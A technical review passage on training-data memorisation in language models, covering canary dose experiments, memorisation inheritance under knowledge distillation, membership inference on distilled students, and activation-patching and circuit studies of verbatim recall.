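Schwarzschild and colleagues controlled how often a model saw each text better than the other studies did, because they planted the texts themselves. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify customers' questions to a bank. They added 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a random four-digit code, and varied how often each one appeared (its dose). The median canary exposure scores, out of a maximum of 13.29, were as follows.

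| Dose | Median canary exposure score | Equivalent rank among 10,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | about 5,100 |
| 4 | 3.95 | about 650 |
| 8 | 8.90 | about 20 |
| 16 | 13.29 | 1 |

The zero-dose model had the same fine-tuning but no canaries. Its score matched random ranking, so the codes weren't predictable, and learning to classify questions didn't make them predictable. This one baseline can control for both predictability and drift only because the codes are random.

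The dose needed varies a lot between set-ups. Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned on questions about financial reports, had a median score of only 2.46 at a dose of 16 but reached the maximum at 32. The researchers replaced ordinary examples with canaries to keep the amount of training constant. At a dose of 16 in the bank experiment, canaries make up a tenth of the training data, so the results don't translate directly into a safe number of repetitions for one real record.

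### When the prompt already contains the code

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt and a reply, and the loss usually covers only the reply. The model is therefore trained to predict the reply from the prompt, but not to predict the prompt itself. In the experiments above, the reply contained the code and the prompt had "[redacted]" where the code would have been, so the model could produce the code only by linking it to the rest of the prompt.

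The outcome was very different when the prompt included the code. After 64 appearances, GPT-OSS-20B copied the code into its reply every time, and it did the same when the researchers substituted a different code. But when the researchers hid the code at test time, the median score was 1.18, barely above chance. For Qwen3-14B it was 0.87 after 512 appearances. This is probably because a model that can copy the digits already predicts them almost perfectly, which leaves very little loss to push it towards learning them.

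A clinic that trains an assistant to tidy up notes, with the reference number in both the draft and the finished version, may therefore run a much lower risk than one that trains it to supply the number from a patient's details, even though both models would have seen the number equally often. But this protection depends on leaving the prompt out of the loss, because a model trained on whole documents would also have to predict the number's first appearance.

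Visible codes can also be harmful. When the researchers wrote the code in binary in the prompt, so the model had to convert it, the scores were usually between those for visible and hidden codes.

### Timing and neighbouring texts

Even when a hidden code appears a fixed number of times, how strongly a model memorises it can depend on when it appears and on how the learning rate changes during training. In the bank experiment, with eight appearances and a constant learning rate, the median score was 3.68 when all eight came in the first fifth of training and 13.29 when they came in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell towards zero, the order reversed, with a median of 8.76 for early appearances and 1.32 for late ones.

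A canary's score also depends on the other canaries in the same run. Codes that appeared four times had a median score of 3.95 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when other canaries appeared 16 to 64 times. The second set-up contained 1,856 canary examples in total and the first contained 256, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from the repetition of the other canaries or the total number of examples.

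In an experiment with Qwen3-4B that kept the number of canaries constant, researchers fixed the positions of 64 canaries and moved a second set of 64 from just after them to just before. This raised the scores of 86% of the first set, by a median of 4.77 points, which corresponds to a rank about 27 times better. Merely learning the format of a canary doesn't seem to be the cause. In a single run with 512 different canaries, each appearing once, in place of the second set, the first set's median score was lower than with no extra canaries.

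The effect of training on one text can depend on which other texts the model sees and when. In Qwen3-1.7B, canary codes that appeared twice scored well above the baseline when other canaries in the same run appeared more or less often, but no better than the baseline when every canary appeared only twice. An auditor who plants canaries with many different repetition counts in a single run, which takes the least compute, may therefore wrongly conclude that two exposures alone are enough to leave a trace.

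## What extraction tests find in distilled models

A distilled model, or student, usually reproduces less of its training data than a model of the same size trained directly on that data. In the main experiments by Borkar and colleagues, distillation reduced the memorisation rate by more than half. In translation, however, student models reproduce slightly more of the original data than directly trained models do. Tests on a student model can also reveal whether its teacher trained on a text, even if the student never did.

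### Teacher, baseline and student

In their main experiment, Borkar and colleagues used a million web texts of 256 tokens each. They fine-tuned the Pythia 12B teacher for three epochs. They then trained two copies of the pretrained Pythia 1.4B for four epochs, one as the student, using soft distillation, and the other as the baseline. They ran the standard extraction test on every text, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The table shows the share of texts that each model completed and includes results for other datasets and model families.

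| Models and data | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web text | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia articles | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, synthetic text | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, web text | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, web text | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

Other ways of counting gave similar results. With a BLEU threshold of 0.75, the Pythia baseline came close to reproducing 1,104 web texts and the student 502. With a 100-token prefix and suffix, the baseline completed 630 texts and the student 316. In all three families, the student had a lower loss on held-out web text than the baseline, so the students had not simply learned less.

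A student's rate also depends surprisingly little on its teacher's. The OLMo-2 teacher completed 27 times as large a share of the web texts as the Pythia teacher, but the OLMo-2 student's rate was 0.09%, compared with 0.07% for the Pythia student.

### How much the student inherits

Borkar and colleagues count a text as inherited if the teacher and the student complete it and the baseline doesn't. They trained three students and three baselines with different seeds, and pooled the texts that each group memorised. On web text, the Pythia teacher completed 1,955 texts that the baselines did not. The students completed 18 of these (0.9%).

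The paper's introduction gives a different figure for inheritance, 2% of the teacher's memorisation, and reports that the student recovers 78% of the teacher's advantage in generalisation. These numbers fit the Qwen-3 experiment rather than the main Pythia one. The Qwen-3 student closed 78% of the perplexity gap between baseline and teacher, and the published rates imply that it inherited 2–3% of the texts that only the teacher had memorised. The Pythia student closed only about a fifth of the gap. The 18 Pythia texts are 2.5% of the 706 that the student memorised, but the introduction's 2% is a share of the teacher's memorisation.

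The results depend heavily on the choice of denominator. The figures in the table's right-hand column are estimates from the published rates, except in the first row.

| Models and data | Inherited texts as a share of all texts the student memorised | Inherited texts as a share of those the teacher memorised and the baseline didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web text | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia articles | 9% | about 0.6% |
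| OLMo-2, web text | 13% | about 0.1% |
| Qwen-3, web text | 27% | 2–3% |

OLMo-2 has the second-highest share in the left-hand column and the lowest in the right-hand column because its teacher memorised so much. A clinic needs the right-hand column to estimate how likely a note stored only in the teacher is to reach the student. It needs the left-hand column if it has already found notes in the student and wants to estimate how many probably came through the teacher. Even then, it can't be sure that the teacher's exposure was the cause without comparing the student with one whose teacher never saw the notes.

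### Could the student complete these texts before distillation?

Of the 706 texts that the Pythia student memorised, the teacher and the baseline both completed 676. Borkar and colleagues call such texts easy to memorise. Before distillation began, they could predict almost perfectly which texts the student would memorise. A simple classifier that used only the teacher's perplexity and the text's compressed size had an AUC of 0.9998. When they used two more features, compressed size was by far the most important of the four.

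The classifier would be less precise in practice than this suggests. The researchers tested it on samples with three non-memorised texts for every memorised one, but the full dataset has about 1,400 for every memorised one. At the same error rate, it would flag all 706 memorised texts and about 2,000 others. A developer could still delete every flagged text, since together they make up only about 0.3% of the million texts in the dataset.

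The more serious problem is that the original Pythia 1.4B might have completed many of the 706 texts before distillation. The prediction implies that many of them compress very well, and such text is repetitive, like the lists and templates that models can often complete without having memorised them. Borkar and colleagues don't report testing the original model on these texts. They rule out duplication on the grounds that the dataset contains no duplicate sequences, but it could still contain near copies, such as pages built from the same template.

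If the original model could already complete many of these texts, distillation would look more protective. Suppose it could complete 500 of the 706, and the baseline completes the same 500. Direct training would then have added about 1,200 texts and distillation about 200, a reduction of 83% instead of 58%. Most of the 706 would also no longer be evidence that the student had stored anything during distillation.

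Borkar and colleagues trained a student without the 706 texts, which comes close to testing whether a student must train on these texts during distillation to reproduce them. However, they don't say whether this student could still complete the texts. If it could, training on them during distillation isn't necessary.

A smaller experiment on pretraining data gives indirect evidence that distillation may disrupt old memories as well as prevent new ones. The researchers took a checkpoint of Pythia 2.8B and distilled a larger model into it for five epochs, on about a million texts that came next in Pythia's training data. The baseline was the next checkpoint of the same 2.8B model, which had trained on those texts once. The baseline completed 2,785 of them and the student only 638. One exposure rarely makes a model recite a 50-token passage, so the starting checkpoint could probably complete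 many of the 2,785 already. If so, distillation made the student worse at completing text it could complete before.

Borkar and colleagues found no overlap between the texts that Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 memorised, and attribute this to differences between the architectures. The result seems to count against predictability as an explanation for memorisation, since text that is easy to guess should be easy for all three. But the complete lack of overlap is suspicious, because the OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 baselines completed about 4,000 and 8,600 of the million texts, and even two random selections of those sizes would share about 34. Models that all favour compressible text should share more. Part of the reason may be that each family splits text into tokens differently, so the same 50-token test covers different words.

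### Re-exposure in hard distillation

For hard distillation, Borkar and colleagues gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each text and had it generate the next 206 by greedy decoding. They then trained the student on the resulting text with ordinary cross-entropy. The student completed 50 of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the baseline hadn't, compared with 18 under soft distillation. The researchers conclude that hard distillation carries a greater risk of passing on the teacher's memorisation.

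The extraction test uses the same 50-token prefix and decoding method as were used to generate the student's training data. If the test counts a text as memorised by the teacher, the true suffix must therefore appear word for word in that data. All 50 inherited texts did. They came from the teacher, but the student trained on them like any other text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) makes the general point that if a teacher can recite its own training data, any student trained on its output is exposed to that data.

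The baseline trained on the same 50 texts without memorising them, so exposure alone can't explain why the student did. Perhaps the teacher's writing was easier to learn than real web text, which left the student more capacity for the few unusual passages. Sumit and colleagues suggested the same explanation for planted behaviours.

Re-exposure is easier for the clinic to deal with than a hidden transfer would be, because the clinic can search the teacher's output for its notes and reference numbers and delete any matches before training the student.

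Soft distillation can be riskier than hard distillation. Mansurov and colleagues made teacher models refuse requests containing a trigger. This behaviour passed only weakly to students trained on the teacher's text, and much more strongly to students trained on its probabilities. A search of the text would not have found much in either case.

### Why distillation may reduce recall

To explain the lower rate under soft distillation, Borkar and colleagues examined 696 texts that the teacher and the baseline completed but the student did not. For each suffix they measured the log-probability of the correct tokens and the average entropy of the model's predictions. At position *t*, the entropy is

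$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})\log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

where the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens, and high when it spreads the probability widely.

The teacher and the baseline both gave the correct tokens high probability, but the teacher had low entropy and the baseline's was clearly higher. The student gave the correct tokens low probability and had high entropy. Borkar and colleagues conclude that these texts are too complex for a model with 1.4 billion weights. Cross-entropy still forces the baseline to favour the correct token, which they call forced memorisation, whereas the soft loss lets the student remain uncertain.

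The choice of texts explains part of this pattern. Greedy decoding completes a suffix only if the model ranks every correct token first. The student failed to complete these suffixes, so it must have ranked at least one correct token lower in each, and it was bound to give them a lower probability. The difference in entropy between the teacher and the baseline is more informative, because both completed the texts.

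The argument also has a gap. If the teacher has memorised a text, its probability for the correct token is close to 1, so the soft target should encourage the student to memorise the text almost as strongly as a one-hot target would. The temperature may explain why it doesn't. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over 100 tokens. At a temperature of 2, the target for the correct token falls to 0.50, and the 100 unlikely tokens receive the other half. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would still recite the text at a temperature of 1. But a small student can't match it perfectly, and half of the target probability is now on tokens that don't help it recite the text. This explanation fits the same paper's finding that raising the temperature reduced the student's memorisation.

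The hard-distilled student completed only 0.07% of the texts, the same rate as the soft-distilled student. It trained on one-hot targets, so soft targets can't explain its low rate. A simpler explanation is that the teacher reproduced the true suffix for only 0.33% of the texts, so for nearly all the others the student never trained on the true suffix. The two methods may reach the same rate for different reasons, although the soft-distilled student also completed about 70% of the texts that the hard-distilled student did.

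### Translation students reproduce more

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found instead that distillation increased memorisation. They trained translation models on five language pairs, with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs each. The students trained on the teacher's translations of the source sentences, while baselines of the same size trained on the original translations. The students reproduced the original translation exactly for 3.4% more sentences than the baselines did, or 1,034 sentences for every 1,000 that the baselines matched.

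An exact match is much weaker evidence of memorisation in translation than in the standard extraction test. The source sentence largely determines its translation, and a short sentence may have only one obvious translation. The students were also better translators than the baselines, which alone would make them match the original translation more often.

Dankers and Raunak therefore also used a stricter measure. They counted a sentence as extractively memorised if the model produced the full translation when given at most 75% of the source. In one case, the student was given the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team", without the words for football, and still produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". The share of exactly reproduced sentences that met this measure was 57% higher in students than in baselines.

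Suppose the baseline reproduces 1,000 sentences exactly, of which 10 are extractively memorised. The student would reproduce 1,034, of which about 16 would be extractively memorised. Exact reproduction rises by 3.4% and extractive memorisation by 57%, but the larger increase applies to a small subset of the reproduced sentences. Even under the stricter measure, some of the sentences counted may be guesses. In a dataset with many article titles about sport, "football" is a reasonable way to complete the name of a national team.

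Re-exposure to the original translations probably explains much of why students extractively memorised more than baselines trained on the whole corpus, a result that Dankers and Raunak find surprising. The teacher reproduced 18.4% of the original translations, so the student's training data contained those translations unchanged. They were the easiest ones for a neural network to reproduce, not a random sample, and the student trained on them without the noisier ones that the baseline also had to fit.

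Two further results support this interpretation. Students were not unusually likely to reproduce the sentences with the highest counterfactual memorisation in the teacher. They also reproduced very little where the teacher had been unsure of its translation. Students in this experiment seem to inherit mostly the easy material from the teacher.

Students can also memorise the teacher's text when it differs from the original. Of the students' extractively memorised sentences, 59% came from the teacher's translations rather than the original corpus. One student had learned to add the website name "AmarillasLatinas.net" to a German translation even when the source sentence was shortened to leave the name out, but the teacher did not add it when given the same input. An audit that compares the student only with the original data would miss such cases, and a hospital might object to a student that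 had memorised its teacher's summary of a patient's record as well as to one that had memorised the record itself.

### Students that never trained on the text

Zhang and colleagues trained the student on separate data, so it could learn about the teacher's texts only through the teacher. Both models reproduced the same number of tokens, out of a maximum of 32, on 11.35% of texts. A text counts even if both models got only three tokens right, so this figure is not the share of texts that the student could recite.

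Their membership results are better evidence, because they chose the teacher's training texts and the unseen texts at random from the same collection. The two groups should therefore be equally predictable on average. Across six distillation methods, the AUC for detecting the teacher's training texts through the student ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. Some information about those texts therefore reached the student, but the signal was often weak. When the attacks on the largest GPT-2 students wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts, they correctly flagged 7.35% of the teacher's training texts on average.

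The leak was larger under hard distillation, particularly when the attacker could tolerate few false positives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's output contained sentences from its private data, which would be another case of re-exposure. They infer this from how well the teacher had memorised its data, not from a search of its output. Smaller students leaked less but were also worse at the task.

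Membership inference and text recall gave opposite rankings of the tasks. Membership was easiest to detect for creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, with AUCs close to 0.90, and hardest for classification, summaries and questions about a supplied passage, with AUCs below 0.60. Recall was highest for classification and questions about a supplied passage, where the prompt can reveal the answer. A brainstormed list has so many possible versions that even a slight preference for the original is evidence of membership.

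Zhang and colleagues also tested individual transformer blocks in the students for traces of the teacher's training data. They added noise to the weights of one block at a time and measured how much the loss changed on the teacher's training texts and on unseen texts. For the OPT-1.3B student, adding noise to the 12th or 13th block separated the two groups best, with AUCs of nearly 0.65. For GPT-2 Large, the paper's introduction gives an AUC of over 0.65 for the 5th block and 0.50 for the 34th, but its results section gives the reverse. The method shows where noise affects the two groups differently, which is not necessarily where the model stores a text.

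### Why the results disagree

*From Teacher to Student* (Singh, 2025) trained GPT-2 students on the same set of instructions. After fine-tuning, its teacher, which has 1.5 billion weights, reproduced 65.4% of the answers exactly. Students trained directly on the data reproduced 33–52%, depending on their size. Soft distillation gave 10–47% and hard distillation 13–32%. Reverse KL gave the lowest rates, 6–9%. It swaps teacher and student in the divergence, and so penalises a student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. The study did not test the original GPT-2 models. Its prompts included any supplied passage, so the models may have copied some answers from the prompt, which may be why the rates are hundreds of times higher than those for Pythia.

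| Experiment | What the student trained on | What counted as recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and colleagues, soft | The texts themselves, with the teacher's probabilities | 50 exact tokens | 58% fewer texts than the baseline |
| Borkar and colleagues, hard | The teacher's continuations, 0.33% of which contained the true suffix | 50 exact tokens | Less than half the baseline's rate |
| Singh | The same instructions as the directly trained model, with the teacher's guidance | The exact answer | 10–83% fewer answers than direct training |
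| Dankers and Raunak | The teacher's translations, 18.4% of which matched the original | The exact translation | 3.4% more sentences than the baseline |
| Zhang and colleagues | Separate instructions and answers | The same number of correct tokens as the teacher, up to 32 | 11.35% of texts, with no baseline |

Exposure probably explains most of the disagreement over hard distillation. The translation teacher's output reproduced the original wording more than 50 times as often as the web-text teacher's. The rate depends on the task, because a good translation will often match the reference, while a web page can continue in countless ways. The clinic's teacher will seldom reproduce a real note if it writes free-form advice, but it may do so often if it fills in a standard form from a patient's details.

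The baselines differ too. The translation baseline trained on noisy web data that the teacher had cleaned up for the student, so the student's advantage comes partly from better data. The web-text baseline was already a competent language model before it trained on the texts, and it then trained on all of them four times. This gave it more opportunity to memorise, which makes distillation look more protective. Neither comparison isolates the effect of having a teacher that had seen the text.

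### Membership leaks when the student writes its own text

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates an answer and the teacher model provides its next-token probabilities at each position. Some developers also give the teacher, but not the student, a correct reference answer. A clinic might do this with reference answers that contain confidential annotations, hoping to keep the annotations out of the student.

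*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker who has a question and its reference answer can tell if developers used that record to distil a student model. The student's loss on the reference answer was almost useless for this, with an AUC of 0.516 for one model trained on mathematics, because training never directly raises the probability of that answer.

Their own attack works in three steps:

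1. It samples eight new answers from the student, after showing it the question and the reference answer.
2. It compares the student's log-probability for each token with the highest log-probability from eight reference models, which trained in the same way on other records.
3. It averages the differences, giving full weight to tokens on which the student beats all eight reference models and little weight to the rest.

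In the mathematics experiment, only about 7% of tokens met that condition, so an ordinary average hid the signal. Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or code, the attack's mean AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier attack on each student. On medical questions, the attack detected 74% of one student's training records while wrongly flagging 1% of records outside the training set.

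This is strong evidence that the student retains traces of individual records. It doesn't show that the student learned the confidential answers, because the attack compares records whose questions were in the student's training data with records whose questions weren't. To isolate the effect of the answers, Lu and colleagues would have to compare students trained on the same questions, one whose teacher had access to the reference answers and one whose teacher didn't.

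LoRA adapters reduced the AUC for that student from 0.97 to 0.79. Differential privacy, which adds noise and limits each record's influence on the weights, reduced it to chance (0.50) but also removed nearly all of the improvement in medical accuracy.

Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, suggest that students may protect training data less well than their teachers. Across 12 teacher-student pairs, attacks had similar overall accuracy on both models, but on the student they recognised more of the training texts and wrongly flagged more unseen texts. This is weak evidence that students leak more, because the same pattern would appear if the attacks simply labelled more texts as training data when used on students.

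### How soft labels can reveal held-out items

The simplest case that Behrens and Zdeborová studied explains how a student can learn random associations that only its teacher trained on. The teacher is a linear model that sorts items into two classes. Each item is a list *x* of *d* numbers, and the teacher multiplies them by its weights *w* and adds up the results. At temperature *T*, its probability *q* for the first class satisfies

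$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{w\cdot x}{T}$$

A soft label reveals the exact value of the right-hand side, while a hard label reveals only its sign. Each soft label therefore gives the student one equation in the *d* unknown weights, and after *d* different items the student can solve for all of them. It then gives the same answer as the teacher on every item, including those it has never seen.

In the experiment with *d* = 1,600, a teacher could memorise just over 3,100 random labels. Suppose it memorises 3,000, and the student receives soft labels for 2,400 of those items. Since 2,400 is more than 1,600, the student can work out the teacher's weights and classify the other 600 correctly. With hard labels, it would do no better than guessing. Soft labels let the student recover the 600 labels it never received because the teacher used the same weights to store all 3,000.

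In larger networks, the student can't simply solve for the teacher's weights, but it can still learn part of the teacher's function. This is how GPT-2 students correctly classified up to 65% of unseen random sequences. In experiments with a simpler network, setting the teacher's smallest probabilities to zero made the students worse on held-out items, so those probabilities carry some of the information. A company may therefore block some of this leak by returning only its model's few most probable tokens.

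A higher temperature made the leak larger in several of these experiments but reduced recall in Borkar and colleagues' work. These results are compatible because a higher temperature shifts weight from the most probable token, the only one that matters for greedy decoding, to unlikely tokens, which carry information about the rest of the teacher's function. A clinic that raises the temperature to reduce extraction rates could therefore make other leaks worse.

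The GPT-2 student had a much easier task than reciting a text. At test time, it received the whole sequence and only had to choose its class, whereas a model reciting a suffix has to get every token right. If a model got each token right 65% of the time, independently, it would complete a five-digit reference number 12% of the time and a 50-token suffix about once in two billion attempts. The teacher and student also had the same architecture, and each soft label covered the whole answer instead of just the next token.

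*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes four students that trained for three epochs on 20,000 synthetic prompts. When the teacher had a new skill, the students learned to answer more than 95% of those prompts correctly. When the answers depended on facts that only the teacher had learned, no student got more than about 30% right. The remaining errors were concentrated at the digits that depended on those facts. At those digits, the teacher was confident, but the student still spread its probability over several candidates.

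## Replacing internal states to find what produces the text

Activation replacement (also called activation patching or interchange intervention) can help show which internal states are responsible when a fine-tuned model reproduces the clinic note, which an extraction test can't do. The researcher copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and checks how the output changes.

### One swap, step by step

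Suppose the fine-tuned model continues "Advised rest and ibuprofen. Ref" with 58203, and an auditor wants to know whether the model's internal state at "ibuprofen" in layer 10 helps produce that number. The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. In the clean run, the auditor gives the model the real prefix and records the probability of 5 as the next token, which is 0.95.
2. In the source run, the auditor gives it a prefix from another note, "Advised ice and paracetamol. Ref", and saves the layer-10 state at "paracetamol". Here the probability of 5 is 0.10.
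3. The auditor runs the model on the real prefix again, but overwrites the layer-10 state at "ibuprofen" with the saved one. The model then computes everything that depends on that state from the new values.
4. The auditor compares the outputs. The probability of 5 is now 0.27.

The swap removed 0.68 of the 0.85 gap between the two runs, or 80%, so the state was necessary for the model to produce the digit. To test whether it is also sufficient, the auditor copies the "ibuprofen" state into the run on the other note. If the probability of 5 rises from 0.10 to 0.61, the state restores 60% of the gap, even though the rest of the prompt is about ice and paracetamol. The other note should be one that the model hasn't memorised, or its states may introduce that note's own reference number.

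*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the sufficiency test on a small copying task. Restoring two of one attention layer's inputs returned accuracy to the clean run's level, so those inputs were sufficient. The two runs can also use the same text. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes a method for locating facts in which researchers add random noise to the name of a person or place in the prompt, then restore one clean state at a time.

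The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls causal methods like this the gold standard for finding which parts of a model matter. But a single swap can mislead. If the states at "knee" and "ibuprofen" both identify the note, replacing either one may change nothing, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that neither matters. A swap can also disrupt the model so badly that it stops producing any sensible text. And a state in a late layer contains whatever earlier layers have added to it, so a successful swap there doesn't show where the model retrieved the number. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise notes that swaps between a base model and a specialised version of it show where information takes effect, which may not be where the model stores it.

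Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) address the last problem in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by swapping weights instead of states. They fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in which films, then ran the original model with the fine-tuned weights at chosen positions in the sentence. Using those weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough by itself. Testing whether a single state is necessary can miss this kind of backup. The models had seen the facts in several wordings, so the result may not apply to a passage that a model reproduces word for word.

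### Which tokens depend on the prefix

Huang and colleagues used swaps to test how much of a memorised text depends on its prefix. While the model was predicting a token of the suffix, they replaced one state in the prefix with a state from a random text, and repeated this for every layer and prefix position. Let $p_l$ be the share of replacements at location $l$ after which the model still produces the memorised token. The dependency score of the suffix's token number $t$ is then

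$$d_t = 1 - \min_l p_l$$

If the token survives every replacement at most locations but only 20% of those at one location, its score is 0.8. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum. But the paper also states that the first token of the suffix always scores 1, which is true only with the minimum.)

They ran this test on 50 planted texts in a model with 160 million weights, and found similar patterns for 50 memorised texts in Pythia 6.9B. Only some of the memorised tokens depended on the prefix, and the share was smaller later in the suffix. Others depended on nearby grammar, as when a closing bracket depends on the opening one. When the prefix mattered, the effect usually came from states in the middle layers, which represent something more abstract than individual words. No single state in the prefix determined the whole suffix.

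Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model fills in some tokens without having stored them. That is plausible for the closing bracket, but a low score doesn't establish it. When the model predicts the thirtieth token of the suffix, its context includes the previous 29, which may identify the text as well as the original prefix did. The thirtieth token could then be fully memorised and still have a score near zero.

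### From the exposed model to its control

Replacing a state with one from a random text shows that the state affects the output, but not that training on the memorised text caused this effect. Huang and colleagues therefore also swapped states between their paired models, which differ only in whether the planted texts were in the training data. They gave both models the same prefix, copied states from the model trained on those texts into the control model, and checked whether the control model began to recite.

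They also wanted to know how much of the work the control model's own weights could do. For the feedforward network (MLP) in a given layer, they compared three swaps. In each one, the control model receives the exposed model's residual stream and attention output, and only the treatment of the MLP differs:

- In the first, the control model's MLP works on its own usual input. The share of tokens recalled is $p_{\text{none}}$.
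- In the second, the control model's MLP works on the exposed model's input. The share is $p_{\text{in}}$.
- In the third, the exposed model's MLP output replaces the control model's. The share is $p_{\text{out}}$.

The ratio *R* is the part of the MLP's effect that the control model's weights can reproduce:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

If the three shares are 10%, 34% and 50%, *R* is 24/40, or 0.6. This means that, given the same input, an MLP that never trained on the text has 60% of the effect of one that did. The ratio is unreliable when the layer has little effect. With shares of 10%, 11.5% and 12%, *R* would be 0.75, but the gap between the first and last shares would be only two percentage points.

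The tokens came from 120 memorised texts, and Huang and colleagues excluded about a quarter of them, which the control model could already predict. For the remaining tokens, *R* was above 50% in most layers, for both the MLPs and attention. It was only about 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, and the researchers think these components probably store some of the memorised information.

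All these values of *R* are for a single token. Some swaps made the control model produce two memorised tokens in a row, but almost none produced four. Two tokens would cover only the first digit or two of the clinic's reference number. Replacing the last layer's states gave the right next token 85% of the time, but this mainly checks that the two models' states are compatible, since the only step after the last layer is turning the state into token scores.

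Huang and colleagues conclude that the memorised information is spread over many tokens. The design of the swap may partly explain this result, because it changes states only in the prefix. The control model processes each token it generates with its own weights, which never stored the text. An auditor could repeat the swap at each new position, but would then be giving the control model the memorised text one token at a time.

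A high *R* is also weaker evidence of general ability than it seems. In the second swap, the MLP's input comes from the exposed model, whose earlier layers may already have retrieved the memorised token. A later MLP would then only have to pass the token on, which any competent MLP could do. The low values in early layers fit this explanation. The results show that much of the computation used to recite a text is ordinary, but they don't rule out a more specific store near the start of the process.

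In another experiment, Huang and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the MLPs. At the higher of two repetition rates, the model still memorised about 40 tokens of each text, or 80% of what it memorised when all its weights could change. They conclude that the MLPs are strictly necessary for memorisation. But the MLPs had twice as many weights as attention, so they had more room to store text. And the tiny adapter that made Llama 2 7B reproduce a sentence from a medical report changed only attention matrices.

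Swapping internal states between a model and its fine-tuned version can also produce effects that neither model shows alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a case where states from the fine-tuned model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04. Overshooting like this is a sign of such an effect, and swapping in both directions helps to detect it.

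Some effects of fine-tuning transfer well between models. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying only 16 directions of the difference between the internal states of a fine-tuned model and its base model recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. So the failure to transfer four memorised tokens doesn't mean that swapping states between models fails in general. Transferring a skill may require less specific information than transferring a passage of text.

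### Circuits for verbatim recall

A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to reproduce a behaviour. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched for circuits in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could complete exactly for 50 tokens, and shortened each prefix until the model diverged from the memorised text. This gave them two tasks, one on starting to recite and one on continuing after the first memorised token.

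A circuit's faithfulness is (*m* − *b*′)/(*b* − *b*′), where *b* and *b*′ are the whole model's results on the clean and the altered prompts, and *m* is the circuit's result. The smallest circuits that reached 85% included one for starting memorised text, with 141 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and one for continuing it, with 14. Random sets of connections scored close to zero. The 141-connection circuit also worked on the continuing task, where corrupting it cut accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to about 13%. The circuits for continuing did badly on the starting task.

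Stopping recall was much easier than causing it. On web pages from Common Crawl, corrupting the 14-connection circuit reduced accuracy from 90.5% to 4.5%. Restoring the circuit in prompts that had diverged from the memorised text raised accuracy from 5.2% to only 23.8% according to the main text, or 8.15% according to the appendix.

The examples raise doubts about whether these circuits have much to do with memory. In the continuing task, one prompt describes a man as "a Pakistani field", which the model completes with "hockey". The altered prompt replaces "field" with "politician". Removing the information that the last word was "field" would stop almost any model from writing "hockey", whether or not it had memorised the page. In the starting task, the source states come from sentences that the model has not memorised but that lead to the same next token, such as a full stop. A circuit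 that makes a full stop more likely isn't necessarily a circuit for recall. Lasy and colleagues could have tested this by running the same search on similar sentences that the model hadn't memorised.

Lasy and colleagues also tested setting the other connections to zero or to average values instead of using the matched prompts. The circuits then performed badly, and accuracy with the continuing circuits fell to 0.15% or less. They attribute this to the unnatural states these replacements create, but it also means that the circuits depend heavily on the chosen pairs of prompts. The search for circuits is also approximate. It estimates the effect of each swap from gradients to avoid running the model thousands of times, and these estimates don't always match the effects of real swaps. They recommend repeating the work with direct replacement.

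### Before and after memorisation

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, compared a model with an earlier checkpoint of itself. They trained small transformers on four-digit sums, 5% of which had a wrong answer. At first the models gave the correct answer even to the sums with wrong training answers. They learned the wrong answers later, which they could do only by memorising them.

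For each memorised sum, the researchers replaced the activation of one neuron at a time in the final model with its value in the earlier checkpoint. For the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the activation of the most influential neuron fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 after it, while the neuron's general pattern over other sums hardly changed. They call such small exceptions outlier heuristics. When they replaced all the neurons of a higher layer, the model lost many of its memorised wrong answers but still solved unseen sums. As a control, they used activations from a random corrupted sum. Even these had little effect in the lower layers, so a weak result there is little evidence for or against memorisation.

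A second task used questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. When the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the hidden states, recall of the memorised answers suffered, though less than ordinary reasoning did. Memorisation therefore seems to build on the usual calculation, even though a model that has memorised the answer doesn't need to work out who the mentor is.

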